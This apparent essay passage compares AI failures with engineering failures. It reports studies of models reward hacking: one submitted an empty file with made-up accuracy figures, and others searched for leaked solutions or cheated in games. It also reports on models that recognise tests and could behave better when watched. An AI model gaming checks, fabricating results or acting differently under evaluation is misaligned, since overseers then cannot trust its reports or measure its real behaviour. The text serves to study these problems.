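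Pope is right about the laws of training, but a search over many options with a faulty measure can exploit a flaw without any hostility. His 99 per cent figure is also reassuring only for some kinds of failure. If 99 training runs in 100 produce a safe model, the remaining risk resembles a manufacturing defect. But if a single model behaves safely in 99 per cent of situations, a user who tries 500 unrelated situations has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one where it behaves unsafely.

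The alignment researcher John Wentworth adds that trial and error can hide problems. Engineers improve a product by noticing faults and correcting them. If developers train an AI on human approval, they remove the faults that people notice and may reward the ones that people miss. Suppose 1,000 candidate models include 90 with visible faults and 10 with hidden faults that make them look better than the sound models. Reviewers who reject the 90 and pick the best-looking model from the rest will pick one of the 10. Inspectors can also miss a crack in a bridge, but a hidden crack doesn't make the bridge look better than a sound one.

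### Models that game their rewards

Developers train many current models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released by late 2025 for reward hacking. Each model worked on 40 tasks, such as searching logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. The instructions did not mention cheating, and every task had an honest solution. A separate program logged each model's actions and recalculated the answers where the model could not reach them. In one task, a model had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. The model detected that the checking program required only a file and three numbers, so it submitted an empty file and made up plausible numbers.

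The table shows how often five of the models used an exploit. The harder versions had the same loopholes but took more work to solve honestly, typically 23 steps instead of 12.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose in all 13 models, though the smallest increases could be due to chance. A rise is expected from a search, because an exploit is more likely to be the best option found when honest solutions are harder to reach. Models that showed their reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72 per cent of their exploits, typically that the shortcut was efficient or practical, which looks more like a search for easy points than hostility.

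The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and the same original training data. In later training, DeepSeek gave V3 mostly worked examples to imitate, but trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The gap between them is good evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, though their later training may have differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls the comparison suggestive and warns against pooling reward-hacking results from different studies into one rate.

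When Thaman closed loopholes by adding stricter checks and limiting the models' access to files, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before.

Even so, models may keep looking for an exploit after someone has removed it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models 20 hard problems from three large open-source projects, with three attempts at each. Gui had put the existing solutions out of the models' reach, but nearly every model tried to find them instead of working out an answer. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. Gui deliberately chose problems hard enough to provoke the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how common it is in ordinary work.

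Five models played text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). Most of them cheated more as the games got harder, and telling them to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it. When models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had started cheating tended to continue.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found reward hacking even in models with no training on the task, and further reinforcement learning did not correct it. It concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of using capable models to optimise imperfect measures. That may explain why models tend to reward hack, but the rates vary too much for it to be the whole explanation. Two of the models Thaman tested, both from Anthropic, never used an exploit on the standard tasks, so training can apparently suppress the behaviour when honest work is fairly easy.

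### Models that recognise tests

An engineer can assume that a steel rod will behave the same way in a laboratory as on a bridge if the load, moisture and temperature are the same. Developers can't safely assume this about an AI model, because it may be able to distinguish a test from real use and behave differently.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

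Those scores measure how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. They don't show how often models consider the question unprompted, and asking may itself affect the answer. Every model also tended to rate real conversations with Claude as more like real use than those with other companies' models, so the choice of conversations can change the ranking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models instead of asking them, and found a difference between test prompts and real ones in all six, with AUROC scores above 0.7.

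A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also covers work which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Even so, an outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

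A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would get a better safety record than it deserved. If it misbehaves at a rate m in real use and recognises a fraction r of the tests, the rate that testers measure is

(1 − r) m

With m at 5 per cent and r at 80 per cent, they would measure 1 per cent. If r rose to 99 per cent, they would measure 0.05 per cent, a hundredth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the figure more precise but no more accurate. More realistic tests would help by lowering r. Researchers have also adjusted the internal activity of a specially trained model so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users, but this requires access to the model's internals.

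### Designers optimise too

Engineers also search among options, which makes the contrast with AI less sharp. Tacoma's slender deck was the cheaper choice, and the theory used to design it left out the motion that destroyed it. A designer who keeps cutting cost or weight while the calculations still look acceptable will tend to remove strength that isn't included in the calculations.

A computer can do the same thing automatically. In topology optimisation, a program decides where to put material within a given space, for example to carry heat away as well as possible. It divides the space into small squares and calculates an approximate result for each layout. Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator*, show that for a wide class of such problems

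true cost = calculated cost + (size of the approximation error)²

The program never overestimates the quantity the designer wants to minimise, because the amount it leaves out is a square and can't be negative. It underestimates most where its approximation is worst. Suppose an ordinary layout has a true value of 100 and a calculated value of 99, while another has a true value of 130 and a calculated value of 90. The program chooses the second, which is actually worse. In practice it often produces a checkerboard of solid and empty squares that touch only at their corners, a layout that looks good only because of the error in the calculation.

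Reward hacking has the same structure, though this case involves no neural network. Pimanov and Oseledets added a penalty for the estimated error, and the checkerboards disappeared from their heat-conduction examples.

Optimisation can also exploit the assumption that parts are perfect. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, explain that designing for the greatest stiffness often produces slender members that all reach their buckling loads together. The ways in which they buckle then interact, which makes the structure more sensitive to small imperfections. For one kind of buckling, their equations imply that the structure can carry approximately

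P = P₀ (1 − 2√(aΔ))

P₀ is the buckling load of a perfect structure, Δ is the size of the imperfection, and *a* measures how steeply the load falls once buckling starts. An imperfection of 0.01 reduces the buckling load by 10 per cent if *a* is 0.25, and by 20 per cent if *a* is 1. Real losses can be much larger. A lattice dome in Bucharest failed at an estimated 40 per cent of the load at which a perfect dome should have buckled. Ferrari and Sigmund's remedy is to limit this sensitivity as part of the optimisation.

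Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* gives a more general model. Trees grow on a 32-by-32 grid, and a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. A program arranges the trees and gaps to maximise the number of trees expected to survive. When sparks fall in the expected pattern, surviving trees cover more than 90 per cent of the grid on average. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through, and a change in the pattern of sparks can cause much larger fires.

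Carlson and Doyle stress that the grid doesn't represent any real forest, but their model shows how a design can become tougher against expected dangers and more fragile against others. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found that giving up some average yield to avoid total ruin makes the model forest more robust. Engineers make a similar trade when they add a safety factor to a bridge.

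The designer's search ends when the structure is built, but an AI model can keep searching for as long as it works on a task. Engineers can also see that a checkerboard pattern is absurd, while a bad strategy inside a neural network may not be visible to anyone.

### Where the physical analogy fits

Attackers can also deliberately cause physical faults that once happened only by accident, as they did with memory errors after learning to use Rowhammer. The electronics had not changed, but the error rate in ordinary use was no guide to how often an attack would succeed. Whether a failure resembles the Tacoma Narrows collapse therefore depends less on the material than on whether anything selects the conditions that cause it.

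| AI failure | Closest engineering case | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on unusual inputs that nobody chose | Alpha particles flipping memory bits | Good |
| Unintended side effects of training, such as emergent misalignment | The hidden flaw in the titanium fan hub | Fairly good |
| Reward hacking | Checkerboards in topology optimisation | Good, but wind and fatigue are poor comparisons |
| Attacks by users | Rowhammer | Good, but wind and fatigue are poor comparisons |
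| Behaving well only in recognised tests | None of the nine cases | Poor |

Ordinary engineering methods suit mistakes that nobody selects. Developers can test a large random sample, estimate a failure rate and add a safety margin. The same methods help with side effects of training if the tests cover the conditions in which those effects appear.

Reward hacking and user attacks need a different kind of test, because a random sample will mostly miss the options that a search would find. Testers have to search at least as hard as the model or the attacker will, and even then, if they find nothing, they learn only that their own search failed. Developers can also correct the measure, as Pimanov and Oseledets did, or close the loophole, as Thaman did, but only after someone has identified the flaw.

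The physical cases are least useful for understanding a model that behaves differently when it can detect a test. Boeing's fuselage test was misleading because it used sound glue in a dry building, and a more realistic test could have corrected both. With a capable model, testers would also have to make the test indistinguishable from real use. Yudkowsky and Soares's one-try argument is mainly about such systems, so the history of bridges and engines is weak evidence for or against it.
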